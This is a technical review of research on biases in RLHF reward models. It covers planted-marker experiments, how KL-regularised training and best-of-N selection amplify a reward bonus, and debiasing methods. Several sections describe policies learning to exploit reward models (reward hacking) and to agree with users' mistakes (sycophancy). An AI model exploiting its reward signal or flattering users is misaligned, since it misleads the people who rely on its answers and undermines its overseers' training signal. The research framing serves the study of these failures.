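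| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Lamparth and colleagues found no change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions and no detectable change in sycophancy. Expressions of doubt add words, and reward models tend to score them poorly, so a length penalty further lowers the reward for including them, which would explain the rise in confidence. The larger drop in trivia accuracy is harder to attribute to substitution, since shorter answers might be less accurate for other reasons. Lamparth and colleagues changed the reward and not the labels, so their experiment shows a risk of label cleaning without testing it.

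Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish successful removal from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response, because the outcome depends on which responses a policy produces when it optimizes the corrected reward. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the policy's responses before and after a correction.

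*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) comes closer to a test with training data. The researchers trained a policy, recorded the ways it exploited the reward model, and used them to make about 15,000 corrective pairs. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs and trained a new reward model, which was about as accurate on the test set as the old one. A policy trained against the new model still exploited it, mostly in new ways. Its reward kept rising while its score on a separate evaluation rose and then fell. Any two training runs are likely to differ somewhat, so a second run against the original reward model would show how many of the new exploits resulted from the correction.

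### Reading a bias that survives

Suppose an experimenter has cleaned the labels, retrained, and found that the reward model still favors the feature. Three explanations are worth checking.

| Explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The labels still favor the feature at equal quality | Balancing left a weight of 0.55 on length | Estimate the feature's weight in the cleaned labels with quality held fixed |
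| The model rewards something that accompanies the feature | Longer replies contain more useful steps | Test on minimal pairs that hold the other property fixed |
| The preference comes from the backbone | No remaining pair contains bold text | Train other backbones on the same cleaned labels, or add pairs in which the feature wins half the time |

Training can also produce a correlation by itself. The correlation between reward and length kept rising as Wu swapped more labels at random, and it reached 0.39 when half were swapped, which leaves no information in the labels about length or anything else. Length is probably so prominent in the text that even a reward model fitted to noise tends to follow it. If so, the direction of the correlation should be random, and other seeds would sometimes produce a reward model that favors short responses. Researchers therefore need to test several seeds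 before treating a leftover correlation as a bias.

### The same labels on different backbones

Two studies trained several backbones on the same labels and reached opposite conclusions about where biases come from.

Christian and colleagues found that the backbone affects a reward model's biases. Training narrowed the gap in how their Llama and Gemma reward models scored words like "freedom" and "love" but didn't close it. Before any reward training, the two language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. The gap depended on the size of the preference dataset, which ranged from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, but little on which dataset was used. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs still showed a striking gap, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the backbone.

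Kumar and colleagues found that the training data matter more than the backbone. They compared seven backbones before and after training on Reddit answers. Before training, each had its own pattern of preferences among the identity prefixes. For example, Flan-T5-Large preferred "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", and Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training, the reward models agreed much more. They consistently favored "I am a woman." over "I am a man.", and both over no prefix. Reward models trained on responses written by a language model preferred no prefix instead.

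The amount of data probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The Reddit datasets overrode the backbones' initial preferences with on the order of 10,000 pairs each, while about 77,000 pairs did not close the gap between Llama and Gemma.

The content of the labels is a better explanation. Reddit answers include a lot of first-person writing, so the votes probably provide indirect evidence about an opening like "I am a woman." Ordinary preference data contain much less evidence about whether "love" or "freedom" is the greatest thing ever. The earlier model of planted pairs illustrates the difference. Suppose two backbones start with weights of 1 and −1 on a feature, the labels favor it 70% of the time at equal quality, and each relevant pair moves the weight by 0.01 times the remaining error. After 1,000 relevant pairs, the gap between the two weights has shrunk by nearly 90%. Reaching that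 point takes 1,000 pairs if every pair in the dataset is relevant, but 100,000 if only one in 100 is.

The studies also measured different things. Christian and colleagues measured how far apart two reward models were, so any remaining difference counted. Kumar and colleagues mostly compared which prefix each reward model favored, but two models can favor the same prefix to different degrees. Gender prefixes, for example, shifted accuracy by an average of 14 points for GPT-J-6B but only 5 for Llama-2-7B. Before reward training, a backbone doesn't output a reward, so Kumar and colleagues prompted it to choose the better of two responses and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Some of the change after training could therefore come from the change in method.

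Running both tests on the same reward models would help settle the question. If the labels' relevance explains the results, the backbones should converge on the prefixes but still differ on the value words. Adding a few thousand comparisons about values should then make them converge on the value words too.

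## Does training a language model against the reward model enlarge a planted bias?

Training a language model against the reward model usually enlarges a planted bias, even when the reward model has copied the bias exactly. The reward model gives a feature a bonus, and a policy trained or filtered for high reward then produces the feature more often. The size of the increase depends on both the bonus and the strength of the training or filtering. A policy that uses a marker in 76% of its responses could therefore come from a reward model that amplified the bias in the labels, copied it or attenuated it, so experimenters have to measure the reward model and the policy separately.

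### One bonus, many possible rates

Suppose a policy opens 20% of its responses to every prompt with a planted phrase. The labels favored the phrase 70% of the time, and the reward model is a faithful copy, so the phrase adds 0.85 to the reward. Developers usually train a policy to earn high reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from their starting values. In the ideal case, the result is an exponential reweighting of the original responses:

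new probability = old probability × exp(strength × reward) / constant

The strength is 1 divided by the penalty's coefficient, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. If reward is otherwise equal, training multiplies the phrase's odds by exp(0.85 × strength). The odds start at 0.25, a rate of 20%. A strength of 1 raises them to 0.58, a rate of 37%, and a strength of 3 raises them to 3.2, a rate of 76%. Under the same assumption, best-of-16 picks a response with the phrase whenever at least one of the 16 has it, which happens 1 − 0.8^16 = 97% of the time.

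The table adds an attenuating and an amplifying reward model trained on the same labels. In the last column, response quality also varies, independently of the phrase and with a standard deviation of 1.

| Reward model | Bonus | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Best-of-16, equal quality | Best-of-16, varying quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuating | 0.20 | 23% | 31% | 97% | 26% |
| Faithful copy | 0.85 | 37% | 76% | 97% | 50% |
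| Amplifying | 2.20 | 69% | 99% | 97% | 88% |

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, so the size of the bonus makes no difference when quality is equal. Reweighting depends only on the size of the bonus multiplied by the strength, so the attenuating model would also produce a rate of 76% at a strength of about 13.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of policy training in their analysis of rater states. In their example, a shift in the raters' state raises the chance of preferring one response from 50% to 53%, which an exact fit turns into a reward difference of 0.12. They show that the policy's odds then change by a factor of exp(0.12 / penalty coefficient). With a coefficient of 0.1, two responses that would have been equally likely end up at 77% and 23%. The 3-point shift in the labels becomes a 27-point shift in the policy,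 and all of that increase comes from policy training.

The policy can also misrepresent the raters without a planted bias. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a reward model that captures human preferences perfectly. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a policy trained without a penalty will always give the first. A KL penalty prevents this but ties the result to the starting policy. In the example above, a penalty strength of 1 would give a rate of 70%, matching the labels, if the phrase had started at 50% instead of 20%. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied responses, so that the ideal policy matches the reward model's preferences. In their tests on two language models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%.

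### The covariance theorem

The phrase example assumes that responses with and without the feature differ only in the bonus. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia drop this assumption. For any feature and any reward, they prove that exponential reweighting changes the feature's rate by

change in rate = Cov(feature, exp(strength × reward)) / average of exp(strength × reward)

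"Feature" is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and the covariance and average are over the starting policy's responses to one prompt. For the phrase at a strength of 1, the exponential is 2.34 with the phrase and 1 without it. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.34 = 0.214 and the average is 1.27. Dividing the first by the second gives a change of 17 points, from 20% to 37%.

The factor 0.2 × 0.8 is the feature's rate times the rate of its absence. It is largest when the rate is 50% and zero when the policy always or never uses the feature, so in those two cases reweighting can't change the rate. This applies to each prompt separately. A policy that uses lists in 57% of its responses overall may use them every time on some prompts and never on the rest, and then reweighting can't change the rate on any prompt.

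When the strength is small, the change is roughly

strength × rate × (1 − rate) × mean reward gap

The mean reward gap is the average reward of responses with the feature minus the average reward of those without it. Its sign therefore gives the direction in which light training moves the policy, but heavy training can move it the other way. Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with a user's mistake, and all of these score 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 10% are excellent and score 5, and the rest score 0. Answers that agree average 1 and corrections average 0.5, so training at a strength of 0.2 raises the rate of agreement slightly, to 51%. At a strength of 1, the excellent corrections make up most of the answers, and agreement drops to 15%.

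Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N:

change in rate = N × Cov(feature, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. With N = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely as before, one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one in the middle is almost never chosen. The outcome of best-of-N therefore depends heavily on the features of the highest-scoring responses.

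### From the labels to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic to connect the reward gap to the labels. For each prompt, they take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, convert the agreeing response's chance of being preferred into log-odds, and average the results. If the reward model can reproduce the label probabilities exactly, this average equals the mean reward gap.

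The statistic averages log-odds, so it can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 70% of the time, and the other 10% win only once in 10,000 comparisons, agreement wins 63% of the time overall. The average log-odds is −0.16, so the fitted reward is slightly higher for corrections on average.

When no reward can reproduce the labels exactly, the gap may differ from the statistic. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which the statistic is 0.32 but the gap is −0.07. They also show that the gap can fall short of the statistic by at most 0.33 if all the win probabilities for mixed pairs, in both the labels and the model, lie between 10% and 90% and the model is off by 3 percentage points on average.

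Shapira and colleagues interpret a positive statistic as a bias in the raters, but the statistic doesn't hold quality fixed, so it isn't equivalent to the strength of a planted bias. GPT-4.1's labels in *Alignment Tampering* would give a large positive value for the keyword "AI", even though GPT-4.1 tends to choose the response without the keyword in matched pairs. For agreement with a mistake, quality differences probably lower the statistic, because corrections are usually more accurate. A positive value would therefore suggest that raters favor agreement enough to outweigh the loss of accuracy.

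Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might like agreement because some of them share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. They didn't test this, but a simple experiment would be to have both the prompt's author and an independent rater label the same pairs, then train a reward model on each set of labels.

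### A penalty that cancels the growth

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest change to the training that would stop agreement from increasing. Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy, they look for the one closest to the ordinary trained policy. They prove that training finds it if the reward for every agreeing response to such a prompt is lowered by

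penalty = log(M1 / M0) / strength

M1 is the average of exp(strength × reward) over the starting policy's agreeing responses, and M0 is the same average over its other responses. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the phrase example, the penalty is exactly 0.85 at any strength, which cancels the bonus and keeps the rate at 20%.

The penalty also cancels any advantage that responses with the feature have for other reasons. That does little harm when the feature is agreement with a false belief, but it would be harmful when the feature comes with better answers. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the correction in training. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty made best-of-N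 selection less sycophantic.

### Tests on mistaken users

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues use what they call bias injection, but they put the bias in the prompts, not the labels. Their prompts are factual questions from existing datasets, including 1,000 from TriviaQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, in versions that pressure the model to agree with the user. In "Answer Suggestion", the user adds a tentative guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In "Are-You-Sure", the user challenges the model's first answer.

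For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher for "Are-You-Sure".

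Next, they divided the prompts by which side had the higher average reward and applied best-of-N to a separate policy, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. As N increased, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favored it and less common on the others. They used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to select the responses, but the sorting was based on responses that other models wrote under explicit instructions. The result therefore shows that the measured gap carries over to a new policy's own responses.

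Shapira and colleagues also compared this policy with a public version that had been trained further with reinforcement learning, and the further-trained version agreed with users' mistakes more often. This comparison is harder to interpret, because most prompts had a gap in favor of correction, so the theory doesn't obviously predict an overall rise, and because the public version wasn't trained against the reward models they had measured.

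These experiments support the step from reward to policy but provide no direct evidence on the step from labels to reward, because nobody changed any labels or trained a new reward model. The responses also aren't minimal pairs. Shapira and colleagues point out that the instruction to support the user may also produce a more encouraging or assertive style, and that they didn't control for length, so part of the gap may come from style or length rather than agreement.

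### Training against a planted liking for bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues did change the labels. They took the reward models from their dose experiment, which they had trained with and without planted pairs, and used them to train policies in three ways:

- Offline DPO trains the policy to raise the probability of the chosen response in each pair relative to the rejected one, using a fixed set of pairs.
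- Iterative DPO does this in rounds, with new responses from the latest policy each time.
- PPO has the policy write responses during training, gets a score for each from the reward model, and adjusts the policy toward responses that score better than expected.

In online methods, the policy keeps generating its own responses during training. *BiasGRPO* (2026), a study of training methods for reducing bias, therefore classes PPO as online and ordinary DPO as offline.

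The first experiment used offline DPO and four reward models: a baseline trained without any pairs containing lists or bold text, one with planted pairs for lists, one with planted pairs for bold text, and one with both. The starting policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, generated five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. All four trained policies used more bold text and more lists than the starting policy. The policy trained with the bold-text reward model used more bold text than the one trained with the baseline.

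Not all of the growth should be credited to the planted pairs, because the baseline reward model also produced an increase, even though it scored the list higher in only 51% of minimal pairs. Zhang and colleagues see this increase as further evidence that deletion doesn't fully remove the bias, but Llama's formatted answers may be better or more detailed.

Best-of-N gave the same pattern on a smaller scale. With the reward model that had both planted preferences, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest for a reward model that preferred each format in at least 80% of minimal pairs. The bonuses for formatting may be small compared with the differences in quality between responses, or Llama may format nearly all or nearly none of its answers to a given prompt.

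To compare training methods, Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3-8B that used much less formatting. They again used the reward model with both planted preferences, and gave offline and iterative DPO the same number of reward queries. The last column shows each policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.

| Policy | Bold text | Lists | AlpacaEval |
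|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Earlier iterative DPO model | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| Earlier PPO model | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

Both online methods, PPO and iterative DPO, produced far more bold text than offline DPO, but only iterative DPO produced clearly more lists. If these rates come from the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the 2-point difference in lists between PPO and offline DPO could be due to chance.

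### Why the online methods drifted further

Zhang and colleagues explain that online methods keep exploring new responses and so exploit the reward model's biases more efficiently. For bold text, this may be because the first round of training produces more examples for the next round to use. The starting policy used bold text in 0.37% of responses, so if each prompt gets five independent responses, fewer than 2% of prompts have one with bold text. Offline DPO has to learn from those few. Once a first round of training has raised the rate to 4%, about 18% of prompts have one, and the policy can learn the preference much faster in the next round. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy was about as biased as the offline policy after 60,000.

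Zhang and colleagues measured the penalty in each round of iterative DPO from the latest policy rather than the original one, which is a second cause of drift. In the phrase example, three rounds at a strength of 1 would take the rate from 20% to 37%, 58% and then 76%, the same final rate as one round at a strength of 3.

The online methods also improved more on AlpacaEval, so they may have optimized both the bonus and quality harder. The experiment doesn't show that they amplify biases more than they improve quality.

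It also has no online run against the baseline reward model. The closest comparison is with the two earlier models in the table. They started from the same policy and used the same code and settings, but their reward models were trained on more data, which didn't include the planted pairs. One used more bold text than any of the policies trained on the planted preference, and the other used more lists. The planted pairs may therefore account for only part of the formatting in the online policies.

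### What a policy reveals about its reward model

Comparing policies can reveal a planted bias in the reward model if only the planted labels differ. The offline DPO experiment with bold text meets this condition, apart from the usual uncertainty from random seeds. It shows that the planted pairs changed how the reward model ranked natural responses, which minimal pairs alone can't show.

An increase in bias in a single policy is much weaker evidence. In *Alignment Tampering*, for example, best-of-N favored the keyword even with reward models that gave it lower scores.

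Even a well-controlled difference doesn't give the size of the bonus. Dividing the change in the feature's log-odds by the strength would give it if training reached the ideal policy, but real training often stops far short of that. Zhang and colleagues' PPO run began with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, nominally a strength of 100. At that strength, a bonus of 0.85 would make practically every response bold, but the actual rate was 23%.

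A biased reward model may also leave the policy unchanged if the policy hardly ever produces the marker. An experimenter can avoid this by first fine-tuning the policy to add the marker to a random 20% of its responses. Comparing best-of-N results under the planted reward model and the random-marker control, at several values of N, would then show how much of the growth comes from the planted labels.

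## If a method removes a planted bias, will it remove a natural one?

Success against a planted marker is weak evidence that a method will remove a natural bias. Most published marker experiments tested ways of removing bias, and the methods usually did well, but the same methods had more mixed results on natural biases. A reward model can ignore a random phrase without losing any information about quality, while ignoring length may also mean ignoring some of the quality that comes with it.

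### Four remedies

Liu and colleagues add training pairs made by swapping responses between prompts. For each prompt, they use its own two responses and four from two other prompts. They label a response written for the prompt as better than one from another prompt, and label two responses from other prompts as tied. In the added pairs, a stock opening that looks good whatever the question therefore appears in the losing response about as often as in the winning one.

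The other three remedies keep the data unchanged and modify the training objective. *Beyond Reward Hacking*, from Meta and the University of Chicago, groups responses by the unwanted feature and adds a penalty when the groups' rewards have different distributions. The pooled version compares the groups across all responses, while the separate version compares them once among preferred responses and once among rejected ones.

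Li and colleagues' method, DIR, uses a small classifier to predict which of two responses has the feature from the reward model's internal representations of them. The reward model's training includes a penalty that grows with the information the classifier can use. In principle, this catches relationships that a simple correlation would miss.

CausalRM, by Yang and colleagues, splits each response's representation into two parts and computes the reward from only the first. Another small network is trained to predict the labels from the second part, while the representation is adjusted to make that prediction difficult. Further penalties limit how much information each part can hold.

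### A marker test with the policy held fixed

Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 10% of chosen responses and no rejected ones. They trained one reward model on this data and another on the same data plus swapped pairs. Gemma-2-9b-it, a language model that hadn't learned the phrase from this data, then wrote 8 or 64 responses to each test prompt. A program added the phrase to 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. The reward model trained with swapped pairs selected responses with the phrase less often.

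Adding the phrase at random gives this test a clear baseline. If 20% of the candidates have the phrase, a reward model unaffected by it will pick one of them 20% of the time. With 8 candidates to choose from, a reward model that always favors candidates with the phrase will pick one 83% of the time, which is how often at least one of the 8 has it.

A count shows why swapping helps. For every 100 original pairs, the phrase wins 10 times and never loses. The full set of swapped pairs adds an average of 38 wins, 38 losses and 58 ties in which only one response has the phrase. If each tie counts as half a win and half a loss, the direction rate falls from 100% to 53%. (The researchers used only a random half of the swapped pairs, and kept those that the original reward model had predicted badly, so their actual counts were different.)

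Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the added pairs entirely remove the effect of such features. That seems too strong, because the response with the phrase still wins every time in the original pairs, and a large model could learn to favor the phrase only when both responses suit the prompt.

### When fine-tuning teaches the marker first

The marker test in *Beyond Reward Hacking* produced more dramatic results, but they are harder to interpret. Each prompt asks a question and adds that the user thinks a certain answer is right but isn't sure. That answer is always correct, so the planted opening "Yes, you are right." is true. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method would stop a policy from agreeing with a mistake.

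The researchers planted the phrase in 1,727 examples at 80/20, which can mean two different strengths. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on a mixture of this data and ordinary dialogue, then trained it with PPO against each reward model. For each test prompt, they drew 50 responses and checked whether all 50 contained the phrase.

| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.67% |
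| Pooled penalty | 62.64% |
| Separate penalty | 19.78% |

This measure can make a small difference look enormous. If each policy used the phrase at the same rate on every prompt, the three rates would be 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8%. If the rates varied between prompts, the last policy might have used the phrase in as few as 20% of its responses. (One sentence in the paper could also mean that a prompt counts if any of the 50 responses has the phrase, which would make the improvement much more impressive.)

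Another problem is that the starting policy already tended to use the phrase by default, as the researchers acknowledge, because it had learned from the chosen responses. A score for that policy would show how much PPO added. For example, if it used the phrase 80% of the time on every prompt, almost no prompt would have the phrase in all 50 responses, so even 19.78% would be an increase.

Yang and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem with its backbone. They first fine-tuned the backbone on dialogue in which 80% of the assistant's messages began with "Sure, here is the response:". They then trained reward models on pairs in which 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones had the phrase. In the test pairs, the better and worse responses each had a 30% chance of getting the phrase.

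| Reward model | Accuracy on test pairs with the phrase |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% |
| InfoRM | 66.8% |
| ODIN | 66.7% |
| Penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking* | 67.1% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% |

InfoRM, an earlier method, limits how much information a reward model's representation can hold. ODIN was designed to separate quality from length. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM, compared with training on unaltered data.

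The standard model's accuracy falls by more than the phrase alone should cause. In 21% of test pairs, only the worse response has the phrase, and in another 21%, only the better one does. If the model always chose the response with the phrase in those pairs and judged the rest as well as before, its accuracy would fall 8.6 points, from 70.6% to 62.0%. The rest of the actual loss may come from poorer judgment of quality or from the extra fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment with the same fine-tuned backbone and a random marker in the labels would help separate these causes.

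### What several planted rates reveal

Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, at several prevalences and direction rates. They measured accuracy on ordinary test pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. With a prevalence of 40% and a direction rate of 70%, the standard reward model scored 84.4% on the ordinary pairs and 82.6% on the altered ones, while DIR scored 87.4% and 88.6%. Adding the phrase lowered the standard model's accuracy by only 1.8 points. DIR led by 6 points on the altered pairs and 3 points on the ordinary ones, so about half of its lead on the altered pairs was already there without the phrase.

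Comparing direction rates gives a better test. Adding the phrase to losing responses should lower the accuracy of a reward model that learned to reward the phrase and raise the accuracy of one that learned to penalize it. The table therefore shows the change in accuracy at a direction rate of 30% minus the change at 70%. A reward model that learned nothing about the phrase from the planted labels would score about zero.

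| Prevalence | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6 points | 1.7 points | 6.2 points |
| 40% | 4.7 points | 1.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 80% | 15.1 points | 4.8 points | 5.2 points |

DIR clearly reduces the planted effect only at a prevalence of 80%. InfoRM has a lower score than DIR in every row, although it isn't given a specific feature to remove. Each score combines four accuracies, so differences of a few points may be noise. But DIR's higher accuracy in most of the original comparisons doesn't establish that it removed more of the bias.

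### How does a method know what to remove?

DIR and the penalty in *Beyond Reward Hacking* both require someone to name the feature and record which responses have it. A program can identify a planted marker perfectly. Length is also easy to measure, but a flattery detector will make mistakes, and neither method can target a bias that nobody has noticed.

Swapping responses needs no such list, but it assumes that an unwanted feature looks the same whatever the prompt. That is true of a stock phrase and roughly true of bold text, but not of agreement with a user's mistake, which depends on what the user said. A borrowed response that agreed with another user doesn't agree with this one, so the swapped pairs do little to offset a real preference for agreement. Removing a planted bias toward the phrase "Yes, you are right." therefore wouldn't show that swapping can remove that preference.

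It is less clear how CausalRM identifies a marker as unwanted. Its first part has to predict the labels, while its second part has to be useless for predicting them. Because the planted phrase helps predict the labels, training should push it into the first part, not the second. Yang and colleagues prove that the method can find the features that really matter, but the proof assumes data from several environments in which the unwanted features behave differently. The marker experiment has a single training set with one planted rule.

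The limits on information may account for much of CausalRM's accuracy on test pairs with the phrase. That accuracy fell from 70.6% to 67.3% without the network that tries to predict labels from the second part. Without either information limit, it fell to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing. These results don't explain why the limits would remove information about the phrase but keep information about quality.

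Limiting information can also remove things a reward model needs. In a separate math test, Yang and colleagues replaced the correct final answer in a solution with a wrong one. The reward fell in 65.0% of cases for the standard model and 86.1% for CausalRM, but only 29.1% for InfoRM. Training against InfoRM lowered a policy's accuracy on the main test problems from 66.9% to 48.0%, often because the policy left out the final answer in the required format. InfoRM had done fairly well on the planted-phrase test in dialogue, but a reward model can pass such a test partly because it responds weakly to many things, including correctness.

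### Why markers are easier to ignore than length

Suppose a reward model scores quality perfectly, and a method then makes its reward independent of some feature. If the feature is unrelated to quality, the reward loses no accuracy. But if the feature is length, and length and quality follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.6, the best reward that is independent of length has a correlation of only 0.8 with quality. It picks the better of two random responses about 80% of the time instead of 100%. This loss occurs even if the raters never cared about length.

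A related problem is that the pooled version of the penalty in *Beyond Reward Hacking* can penalize a correct reward. Suppose winners have an average quality of 1 and losers −1, and the phrase is in 80% of winners and 20% of losers. A reward equal to quality ignores the phrase, but it still averages 0.6 for responses with the phrase and −0.6 for those without it. The pooled version would penalize this difference, but the separate version wouldn't, because the phrase is random among winners and among losers.

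So the separate version suits a marker added after labeling unusually well. It has no such advantage with length, since longer winners may really be better than shorter winners. (The calculation doesn't fully explain the results on the planted phrase. If the pooled version had made the reward model dislike the phrase, the policy should have used it less.)

An intermediate experiment in the same paper used natural features with an artificial correlation. The researchers filtered reviews so that every positive one involved a particular concept, such as food in restaurant reviews, and trained models to classify them as positive or negative. On restaurant and shoe reviews, the separate penalty reduced bias and raised accuracy. On movie reviews, it reduced the three bias scores by at least 60%, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. The pooled penalty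 reduced bias less on the movie reviews but raised accuracy to 88.0%. The effect on accuracy therefore depended on the feature and the data, even though the researchers controlled the correlation.

### The same methods on natural biases

| Method | Planted marker | Natural bias |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped responses | Picks marked responses less often | Best-of-64 responses shrink from 2,992 to 1,770 characters |
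| Separate penalty | 92.67% of prompts falls to 19.78% | Discrimination score falls from 0.121 to 0.084 |
| Pooled penalty | 92.67% of prompts falls to 62.64% | Discrimination score falls from 0.121 to 0.058 |
| DIR | Accuracy with the phrase on the loser rises from 82.6% to 88.6% | Correlation between reward and length falls from 0.533 to 0.468 |
| CausalRM | Accuracy loss shrinks from 11.4 points to 1.7 | Reward varies less with length on math solutions |

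Swapping responses has the strongest result on a natural bias. The responses that the new reward model selected were about 40% shorter, and their length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. Policies trained with DPO improved in the same way. Leaving out the ties barely changed those policies' length, so most of the effect probably came from the pairs that compare a prompt's own responses with borrowed ones. However, accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that features like length matter less in math and code. The drop in length also doesn't establish that the bias is gone. The winning responses in the new training data were shorter on average than the losing ones, so the correction could have gone too far.

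The discrimination scores measure how much a person's age, race and gender affect the policy's decisions in cases such as a kidney transplant. The reward models for this test were trained on real preference pairs that mention such traits. The pooled penalty worked better than the separate one on this bias, although the separate one had worked better on the planted phrase. Someone choosing between them based on the planted phrase results would therefore have picked the wrong one for this bias.

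DIR had a modest effect on length, reducing its correlation with reward by about 12% and shortening the policy's responses from 754 tokens to 679. Even a perfect reward model might have some correlation with length, so the ideal correlation isn't necessarily zero. Li and colleagues also tried correcting length and the planted phrase together, at a prevalence of 40% and a direction rate of 70%. When the losing response contained the phrase, accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 88.6% when they corrected only the phrase and 82.6% with no correction. Real preference data usually contain several biases, so correcting both together may be closer to ordinary use.

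DIR did better on formatting, but that bias was at least partly planted, because Li and colleagues had added their bold and list pairs to the UltraFeedback data. The win rate for bold text fell from 89.0% with the standard reward model to 51.2% with DIR, and the win rate for lists fell from 92.5% to 52.0%. These results don't show that DIR would remove a preference for formatting that came only from raters.

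CausalRM's length test used math problems, where the other reward models tended to give long solutions lower rewards. The standard deviation of its average reward across groups of different lengths was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking* and 0.12 for ODIN. This is encouraging because those two methods were set up to target length and CausalRM was not. The result doesn't show that CausalRM would remove a preference for long answers in ordinary conversation, where length and usefulness are more closely connected.

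None of the four marker tests varied whether the user was right. Their results on "sycophancy" concern a fixed phrase, so natural sycophancy has to be tested separately.

### When the better answers carry the bias

*Alignment Tampering* includes a harder test, because its response generator used the keyword "AI" mostly in good answers. Hahm and colleagues trained three supposedly robust reward models on the resulting pairs: InfoRM, WARM and the swapping method of Liu and colleagues. They then used each reward model to train the same generator with PPO, starting from a keyword rate of 19%. The win rates below compare each trained policy with the starting one, so 50% would mean no improvement.

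| Reward model | Highest keyword rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Over 90% |
| Swapped responses | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

The two methods that limited keyword use also limited the improvement in quality. In best-of-N selection, keyword use and quality rose together for all three.

This test is partly unfair to the reward models, since even one that judged quality perfectly would have raised this generator's keyword rate. But on the matched pairs, all three still scored the keyword version higher, so the methods hadn't stopped the reward from depending on the keyword.

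Hahm and colleagues also repeated the procedure. After each round, they took the best policy, had GPT-4.1 rank its responses to 2,560 new prompts, added the new pairs to the old ones, and trained a new reward model. They then restarted from the original generator. The keyword spread as before in rounds two and three, more slowly in round four, and much less in round five. By then the best policies used the keyword nearly all the time, so most of the added pairs had it on both sides and didn't train the reward model to favor it. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

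### Limiting what the labels can teach

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, restrict the reward model to a written list of behaviors. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each response on every item. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights fitted to rankings of the responses.

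Basing the reward on a list of items can reduce bias in two ways. First, a preference in the labels can't directly affect the reward if it matches no item on the list. In an experiment with gender-biased labels, standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the list-based reward passed on much less of it. Second, developers can read the fitted weights and change them. Gaebler and colleagues found that their fitted reward encouraged sycophancy. When they penalized sycophancy, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training.

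The sycophancy result is closer to a natural bias than any of the marker tests, because the incentive came from a language model's rankings rather than from an inserted phrase. The scoring also addresses the problem that makes response swapping fail. The language model scores sycophancy by comparing the original response with new responses to a version of the prompt that omits the user's opinion. This comparison can show whether the opinion changed the substance of the answer, which the response alone wouldn't reveal.

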